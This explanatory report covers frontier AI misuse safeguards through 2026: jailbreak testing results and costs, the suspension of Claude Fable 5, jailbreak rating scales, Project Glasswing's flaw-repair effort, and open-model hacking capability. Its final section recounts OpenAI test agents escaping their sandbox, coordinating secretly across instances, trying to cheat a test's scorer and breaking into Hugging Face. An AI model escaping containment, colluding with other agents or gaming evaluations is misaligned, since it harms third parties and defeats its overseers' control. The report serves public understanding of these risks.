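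Models have also improved since then. Anthropic now uses two thresholds for this hazard. CB-1 concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. The novice trial is relevant only to the CB-1 kind of danger, and only for people with no training.

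In biology, the filters probably came before the capability they were meant to block. Nobody can say how long before, because we don't know when a model first gave a novice decisive help, or whether any model has.

### How much work it takes to break a filter

AISI's testers act as attackers and have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested, though doing so has become harder. AISI measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. The earlier model took ten minutes because it still had a weakness that was already public. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

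Capability grew far less than 40-fold in six months. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles roughly every eight months, or grows about 1.7-fold in six. By that comparison, safeguards improved much faster than capability, but the hours an expert needs to get past a safeguard and the length of task a model can complete are different measures. An attack that takes one working day is also still within reach of anyone with the skill. AISI's 40-fold figure compares only two models, in the field that companies defend best. AISI found that safeguards improved much more slowly for other kinds of request and on some other developers' models.

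The 2025 precautions were largely about novices, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to find a jailbreak. This is somewhat reassuring, but a novice could instead use a jailbreak that an expert has published.

These results do not fit well with Jensen Huang's comparison of AI to cars, which grew safer as they advanced. AISI found almost no tendency for more capable AI models to resist attacks better. In data from a public attack competition, general capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in models' resistance. AISI concluded that a safeguard's strength depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put into it.

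FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, found the same unevenness among four leading models in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) gathered 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together on requests about five kinds of threat: chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological, explosive, and cyber. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the requests in at least one of these fields. They used the results of the random attacks to calculate the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak with their tools.

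| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is a statistical lower bound. No attack succeeded, so the testers could estimate only the least that a successful search of this kind would probably cost. Grok 4.5 was weakest on cyberattacks, where $24 was enough. It improved on its predecessor, Grok 4.3, in biology, where expert-guided attacks had produced ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 but produced none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so.

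According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and other developers already use defences against these attacks in their products. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore failed because their developers had not done work that their competitors had done. This counts against the assumption that companies will pay for protection when rivals skip it. The weaknesses also matter beyond the two companies, because an attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok next. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard for AI safeguards but, unlike the British regulators after the Comet crashes, has no power to enforce it.

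FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. If Anthropic and OpenAI had waited in 2025 for proof of danger, they would have started that work later and might have released their 2026 models with much weaker filters.

### Two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in several rounds and, according to OpenAI, found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every one. Many took only hours to develop. The jailbreaks worked over long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

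The results differ mainly because AISI had access that no ordinary attacker has. It could read the reasoning of the system that monitored Sol, knew the exact wording of its rules, and saw at once how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. AISI also developed its attacks over repeated rounds, whereas FAR.AI used fixed ones and deliberately excluded methods that adapt to the model's responses. Timing may also have mattered, because FAR.AI's results date from the week after Sol's launch, and by then OpenAI had worked to fix the particular jailbreaks that AISI had reported. AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones.

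The same thing had happened with the previous model, GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

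Together, the tests suggest that the best filters of 2026 stop people who rely on known tricks but not a skilled team with inside information. Neither test shows how Sol would fare against a determined expert with only a normal account, the attacker OpenAI most needs to know about.

Developers can fix a jailbreak quickly once they know about it. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. With the best one it found, the model solved 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks while the safeguards were on, and none after OpenAI strengthened them. AISI's experts still found other jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, agree that companies can usually repair a jailbreak once they learn of it, but say that outside researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell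 them. Gleave has first-hand experience of this problem as chief executive of FAR.AI.

### What strict filters cost

A stricter filter blocks more requests, including some from people who mean no harm. AISI suggests that misuse is easier to defend against in fields where a model's help has few legitimate uses. In cybersecurity, such help has many, and someone checking their own company's software for flaws asks for much the same help as someone planning to break in.

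Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups. It wants Claude Fable 5's classifiers to block everything in the most dangerous group, such as ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems. It also wants them to block the second group, high-risk work such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), even though security professionals do this every day. Anthropic would prefer to allow the third group, which includes searches for flaws that other tools can already find, but Fable 5 still refuses a large share of these requests. The classifiers should allow the fourth group, ordinary defensive work such as debugging, but they sometimes block it by mistake.

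Anthropic deliberately refuses many low-risk requests as what it calls a safety margin, so that someone who gets slightly past the filter reaches only material that would do little damage. OpenAI did something similar with Sol, whose cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI admits that this can be a nuisance for honest users. In biology, it has slightly loosened one layer of safeguards. Without the classifiers, Sol gave a safe response to 94.3 per cent of the most severe biology test requests, down from 95.8 per cent for GPT-5.5. The share of harmless requests it did not refuse rose from 91.7 to 98.9 per cent.

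In July 2026, the guardrails on American frontier models hindered Hugging Face when it tried to use the models to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. That day it also gave a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government placed both under export controls through a directive that *Fable's Return and Fallout* traces to the Department of Commerce. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using the models. It could not reliably check nationality on the spot, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), who was running a script to see when the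 model would stop responding, lost access at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted because officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic disputed from the start that this was serious. In the statement Willison quoted that evening, it said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could do the same things. After reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon for two weeks, it reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had a commercial interest in getting its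 product back on sale, so these claims need independent confirmation, but they are specific enough for others to check. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the episode and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

On 26 June, some American organisations received permission to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often than the old one did. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, to tell it quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to provide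 staff and computing power for joint research.

The American government stopped Fable 5 after three days, and Anthropic had a repair in place within another 18 days, whereas the grounding and repair of the Comet took years. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it in an evening and, once it has a fix, give every customer the repaired version at the same time.

The directive was still poorly suited to the hazard. It sorted users by nationality, which is a weak indicator of whether someone intends to launch a cyberattack. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's briefing, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models. The directive also applied only to Anthropic, whose safeguards were among the strongest that FAR.AI tested. Two weeks after Fable 5 came back, FAR.AI found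 that it could break the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each.

### Grading jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic responded with a draft severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Frontier Model Forum has since proposed its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, and Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* notes that the two closely resemble each other.

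The Forum's framework covers cyberattacks and scores each jailbreak from zero to three on four measures: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The first measure matters most and limits the others, so a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new cannot get a high rating, however easy it is to use or find. If officials had accepted Anthropic's test results, they would have rated the bypass that Amazon found very low on such a scale. The Forum is taking comments on this version of the framework until 21 December and advises people not to rely on it before then.

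Both scales rate a jailbreak's severity relative to the tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been rated severe. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because the flaw is well known and every security scanner detects it.

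This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it can mislead as a measure of danger, because a jailbreak's score also falls when other models without safeguards acquire the same ability. The Forum stresses that a score of zero does not mean a jailbreak is harmless. AISI expects other models to catch up, since the cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly. It thinks that strong filters on the leading models can delay attackers' cheap access to a capability, and it calls the time this gives defenders to prepare an "adaptation buffer". Its December 2025 report put open models four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones, so even a filter that nobody breaks may not hold a capability back for longer than that.

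## Claude Mythos Preview and the defenders' head start

On 7 April 2026, two months before it sold the filtered Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with similar hacking ability. Anthropic judged it better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic declined to sell it and instead offered it, through Project Glasswing, only to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their code before attackers had a comparable tool.

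Here, the protection is the repaired software. A repair works against human hackers and every AI model, whereas a filter on one company's model does nothing once an attacker switches to another company's. But people have to check each flaw, write a fix, and install it on every affected machine. Anthropic held the model back to give them time to do that.

### How fast the hacking ability grew

AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By May, AISI had tested a newer version, which finished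 in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI also tracks the time horizon for hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, which multiplies it by 2.8 in a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which multiplies the horizon by 5.9 in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. In May, AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of an even faster trend.

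The test also had too few hard tasks to measure the model's limit. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. The network exercises have a different weakness, because the attacker starts inside the network, nobody is defending it, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but said it couldn't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

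Some people doubted that the model was a leap. One of their arguments, described by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, is that GPT-5.5 did equally well on a range of cyber tests and no catastrophe followed its release. But GPT-5.5 was released with filters, so its record is weak evidence of what would have happened without them. The speed with which a competitor caught up suggests the whole industry was close to this level, which made repairs more urgent.

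### Who got access

The founding partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, also joined, voluntarily helping to prepare for a danger that had not yet materialised. About 50 organisations had access at first. In June, Anthropic added roughly 150 more in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many of the new partners supplied code that other organisations rely on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

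Partners found flaws very quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reports that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

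Companies that own their code can also repair it quickly. Anthropic sells a scanning tool called Claude Security, which businesses used with a weaker public model to patch over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes a later statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These are the companies' own figures, and outsiders cannot check most of them, because publishing details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers.

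### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Open-source software has been much harder to repair. Anyone may use and inspect this code, volunteers often maintain it, and much of the internet runs on it. Anthropic has scanned it with Mythos Preview and other Claude models and published running totals on a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The September figures below come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and the November figures come from the latest version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

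| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | About 2,560 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

By November, maintainers had patched about one reported flaw in eight. The number of unpatched reports rose from 1,499 in May to 4,458. Over that period, Anthropic sent them about 21 reports a day, and they released about three fixes a day. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports, even if no more arrived.

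That calculation overstates the backlog of real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, often because maintainers had asked for everything at once. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, had assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports by early November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says 19 of those were not vulnerabilities and the other six were minor. Claude also tends to exaggerate severity. Of the flaws that both rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3 per cent high or critical.

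Human checking is the slowest part. Before Anthropic reports a flaw in the usual way, an outside security firm reproduces it and judges how serious it is. By November the firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94 per cent of those. In October Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* quotes Anthropic as admitting it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Some maintainers had asked Anthropic in the spring to send reports more slowly.

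Critics think the project was oversold. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called it a fantastic public relations move and objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. Patrick Garrity, who tracks the project for the security company VulnCheck, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the public ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. But the ledger seems incomplete, because he has traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic. Only two of those 442 are known to have been used in real attacks. VulnCheck has a stake in the argument because it sells information about which flaws attackers are using, but its figures come from public records.

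Garrity reads the low number of attacks as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but it is at least as consistent with the project working, because defenders learned about these flaws first. His other main finding is that around 1,650 of the flaws Anthropic found were duplicates, which he takes as evidence that other people find and fix the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in the queue. This is more worrying, because if other defenders can find the flaws independently, attackers can too.

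### Computing the adaptation buffer

The term "adaptation buffer" comes from a 2025 essay by Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member. She uses it to mean the time between a capability's first appearance at a leading developer and its wide availability. Project Glasswing was an attempt to use that time.

The Mythos Preview buffer began on 7 April for outside defenders, though Anthropic had the model for some time before that. When the buffer ended depends on what counts as wide availability.

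| Event | Date in 2026 | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows similar hacking ability | By the end of April | About 3 weeks |
| Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5, with filters | 9 June | 9 weeks |
| Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 can finish the 32-step exercise | 27 July, the planned date for publishing its weights | 16 weeks |
| Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 reaches the level of Mythos Preview, in one expert's judgement | By mid-September | At most about 23 weeks |

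Anthropic was therefore the only developer with this capability for a very short time. GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step exercise in 3 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview's first result. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards robust enough to put such a model on general sale. It released Fable 5 a week later. Filters on GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 kept the defenders' head start from ending with those releases, so their preparation time depended partly on how well the filters worked.

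An equally capable open-weight model ends the defenders' head start for good, because anyone with the parameters can usually train away its refusals. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open models with closed ones that performed equally well. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the best closed models of February on short hacking tasks and Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on network exercises. That put the best open model 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed by about four months across AI abilities in general.

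AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would reproduce April's jump as quickly. The first sign came from Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot has published, as TechInformed confirms. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished the exercise in 1 of 10 attempts. CAISI is the Commerce Department centre that also tested Fable 5's safeguards. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Researchers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. The best models used about 20 of them to run code of their own choosing, the most dangerous outcome, and Kimi K3 did so with none.

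GLM-5.3 got closer, and Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that by all measures it crossed the threshold that Mythos Preview had set. Lambert generally supports open models and says he is not a cybersecurity expert, so his judgment is weaker evidence than a government test. But a later result fits his view. In November the testing company Vals ran models against mock corporate networks. An open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek completed 73 per cent of the tasks, and OpenAI's Daybreak model, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81 per cent. *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news report from The Geek, puts the cost of one attack at $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol.

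The adaptation buffer for this level of hacking was therefore between three and a half and a little over five months. The lower figure applies if one success in ten is enough. Both figures are near the short end of the 4 to 7 months that AISI's July measurement implied. Anthropic had said in June that it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, but at least one open model arrived sooner.

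Defenders with the newest closed models keep an advantage after the buffer ends, because those models continue to improve. If task length doubles every 4.7 months and open models trail by 4 to 7 months, the best closed model can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open model can. In October Anthropic claimed that an unreleased model had combined four flaws in Chrome to get past several layers of the browser's protection. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* points out that nobody outside the company has repeated the test. If the claim is right, a new buffer has started for the ability to combine flaws in this way.

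### How long repairs take

A buffer of four or five months is enough only if flaws can be repaired within that time. Anthropic found in May that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Organisations then have to install the patch. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that they needed about 55 days after a patch came out to repair half of the flaws on an American government list, even though attackers were already known to be using those flaws.

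Two weeks plus 55 days is 69 days, which leaves 42 days of the shorter buffer estimate, 111 days, to find, confirm and report a flaw. A single flaw can get through the whole process in time, at least in the faster half of organisations, but thousands can't if they have to wait for the same few people to check them. Most of Anthropic's candidate flaws were still waiting to be checked after seven months.

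Hospitals have shown how slow patching can be. In March 2017, Microsoft issued a patch for the Windows flaw that the WannaCry worm exploited two months later. The worm still disrupted at least a third of National Health Service trusts in England, and hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. Utilities may also have to shut down a pump or turbine to update the computer that controls it. Access to Mythos Preview helped power and water companies find flaws sooner, but it did not make those shutdowns easier.

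A patch can increase the danger for people who have not installed it, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. By convention, researchers therefore wait about 45 days after a patch appears before publishing the details of a flaw. This gives users some time to update, but attackers can still study the patch in the meantime.

### What happened when the buffer ran out

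In the second half of October 2026, so many critical flaws in popular software came to light that people began to call it "Black October". The flaws included one in the programming language PHP and one in GitLab, a service where companies store and develop code. Lambert cites reports that specialists who respond to cyberattacks were overstretched and that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Cryptocurrency companies suffered large thefts long before these models existed, so the suspected Binance theft is poor evidence of anything new.

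A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview itself had been published in April. GLM-5.3 had been out for more than a month without much visible change. After Black October he still largely stood by this argument, but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expects software companies to go through an expensive period of forced change, while public infrastructure keeps working.

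On the evidence up to early November, society has survived the end of this buffer. That supports the second premise of the reassuring argument, at least for hacking at this level. It doesn't show that defenders finished preparing in time, since the October disclosures came from flaws still present in widely used software. It is also hard to tell how much Project Glasswing contributed, because nobody can observe what would have happened in October if the partners had had no head start.

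### Does AI favour the defender?

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes the best argument for optimism. His 2025 essay *My response to AI 2027* responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems overpower humanity within a few years. Buterin objects that the scenario makes the leading AI far more capable while leaving everyone else's defences roughly where they are. He thinks the same progress would transform defence.

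Software is one of his main examples. He accepts that if only an attacker had a superintelligent bug-finder, they would find many bugs in the short run. But if such tools are openly available, developers can run them on every new version and fix the bugs before release, leaving nothing for an attacker with the same tool to find. Developers also get to search first, because nobody outside the company can attack a program it hasn't released.

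Firefox is a good test of this, since Mozilla has used each generation of Claude on it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes Brian Grinstead, a senior Mozilla engineer, who says each round "has left fewer, subtler bugs to find", as Buterin would predict. But Grinstead adds that Mythos 5.2, the November version, roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding vulnerabilities. The same month, OpenAI said its new GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. In a test that Lambert describes, Epoch AI used the open GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. So one of the most carefully examined programs in the world still had serious flaws after seven months of this work, and better models kept finding more. The number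 of flaws must be finite, but nobody knows how many remain.

AI can speed up repair as well as discovery. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a report that OpenAI scanned the core of the Linux operating system and prepared patches for 948 potential issues for $1.2 million, or under $1,300 each. OpenAI says the software's owners have since patched everything it reported, a far better record than the one on Anthropic's dashboard. If others can repeat this, the shortage of people to write fixes may not last.

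Defenders can also restrict access to code instead of hunting for its flaws one at a time. Anthropic examined 25 open-source projects for code that was unnecessarily exposed to strangers. In response, the developers of OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers, released a version that blocks access to about 20 per cent of its code until a user logs in. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* quotes Anthropic's argument that closing off code reduces the risk from every unknown flaw in it at once. This shortens the queue for human checking, because nobody has to find the flaws first.

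Buterin's argument works best for a company that owns its software and can send updates to every user, as a browser maker nearly can. It works much less well for a hospital whose scanner no longer gets updates from its manufacturer, or for a volunteer who maintains a program in the evenings. Developers may eventually release software with hardly any bugs, but old versions will remain in use for years, and attackers will have better tools for finding flaws in them. Anthropic itself described the period in which people find flaws quickly and repair them slowly as a time of new risks.

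An attacker also needs only one way in. Suppose an organisation's systems contain 100 serious flaws, and each has a 99 per cent chance of having been repaired. If the repairs are independent, the chance that all 100 have been repaired is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the organisation probably still has a gap. In practice, though, one flaw is often not enough. The attacker against Firefox would also have to get people to visit the website, and the attack on Chrome needed four flaws in a row. Well-run networks have several layers of defence so that a single flaw doesn't let an attacker through, and monitoring can catch an intruder between steps, but small organisations often lack both.

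Nobody can switch off GLM-5.3, an open model, the way Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 in June. If researchers discovered that an open model was much more dangerous than they had thought, every existing copy would still work, so defenders would have to rely entirely on repairs and monitoring.

Lambert accepts much of this but still thinks open models add balance, because defenders can use them too. Some security researchers complain that OpenAI's limits on its defensive programme leave them worse equipped than attackers who run open models with the safeguards removed. Hugging Face had this problem in July, when it needed an open model to investigate a break-in. Project Glasswing had about 200 partners in June, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. By November Anthropic had widened access considerably,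 and any business customer of its Claude Security product could use Mythos 5.2 through that product. Giving the makers of the most important software a head start was a sensible use of the first few months, but it could not protect the many organisations outside the programme that had to install the resulting fixes.

### Why the same plan would work less well in biology

Mythos Preview could help defenders directly because finding a software flaw is most of the work of fixing it. Once a programmer knows which line of code is wrong, the repair may take minutes to write and can then be copied with almost no effort. A model that discovered how a virus could escape human immunity would give an attacker a design to work from, but defenders would still need a vaccine or a drug, trials to show that it was safe, factories to make it, and people willing to take it.

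In the fastest example, scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and a regulator first authorised a fully tested vaccine against it nearly eleven months later, in December. Most of the world's population was vaccinated later still. If open models trailed in biology by as little as they do in hacking, an adaptation buffer would end at least five months before the first doses were ready.

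Defenders have advantages in biology too. An attacker with a hacking model needs only a computer, whereas someone making a pathogen needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Few of the novices in the 2025 trial managed the core laboratory work, even with AI's help. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can check their customers' orders, and this works whether the buyer's instructions came from a closed or an open model. Buterin would add protections that don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance, such as cleaner indoor air and faster detection of infections.

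Those measures are the closest biological equivalent to closing off unnecessary code, because they reduce the danger from many unknown threats at once. But somebody has to install air filters building by building, and a few months' warning from an AI developer would not be nearly enough. Most of that work would have to be finished before a model with the dangerous capability existed.

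## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

Filters and software repairs protect against people who intend to do harm with an AI model, but nobody intended harm in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was giving its agents a hacking test inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct route to the internet. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July 2026 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This was a limited loss of control, and the safeguard that failed was containment.

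Most of the details come from two reports published on 26 August, one by OpenAI and the other by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, wrote METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### A test that many agents could not pass

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent must use a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of data, which proves that the attack worked. There are 198 tasks that no model has solved, and some of those are probably impossible. These unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the test, but OpenAI found that they accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

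OpenAI had given each agent its own sandbox, and the agents weren't supposed to communicate, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a software service they shared. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began.

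These agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The prototype did most of the work. OpenAI had trained it to be unusually persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

OpenAI first said, on 21 July, that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. METR thinks the some 700 agents that attacked the company were mainly looking for clues about how the scoring program worked. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they expected the program to check how they had got it and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

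METR based this reading on the agents' messages and on their chains of thought, the reasoning these models write out as they work. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and joined because it would help the others cheat. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In its August report, OpenAI still describes the agents as looking for solutions to copy. It first treated the underlying problem as a security failure, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* now attributes the affair to models that resorted to misaligned strategies when tasks were hard.

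The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the agents also accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that they had altered its public models and datasets.

### How long each response took

The attack itself began on 11 July, but OpenAI had its first warning more than six weeks before.

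| Event | Date in 2026 | Time from the first break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the open internet, and an OpenAI team notices at about this time | 26 May | 46 days before |
| A security alert leads staff to the hacking test, which they allow to continue | 27 June | 14 days before |
| OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the shared service, and begins repairs | 5 July | 6 days before |
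| Agents reach the internet again | 8 July | 3 days before |
| Agents first break into Hugging Face | 11 July | |
| Hugging Face cuts them off | 13 July | 2 days after |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing whose agents were responsible | 16 July | 5 days after |
| An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts its investigation | 19 July | 8 days after |
| OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | 20 July | 9 days after |
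| OpenAI stops all work with the research prototype | 25 July | 14 days after |
| OpenAI and METR publish their reports | 26 August | 46 days after |

Hugging Face did well to stop the attack within about two days, over a weekend. Its detection system used AI to sort through security signals, and its staff used AI agents to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But Metz and Stone note in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the attacking agents did much of their work within 13 hours, which was faster than even this quick response.

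OpenAI took much longer to realise what its agents had done. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data had been affected. It traced the attack partly because its agents had also attacked OpenAI. On 19 July, it noticed unusual activity in its own systems, where agents went on to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security-monitoring tool. Some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that they matched the ones it had lost.

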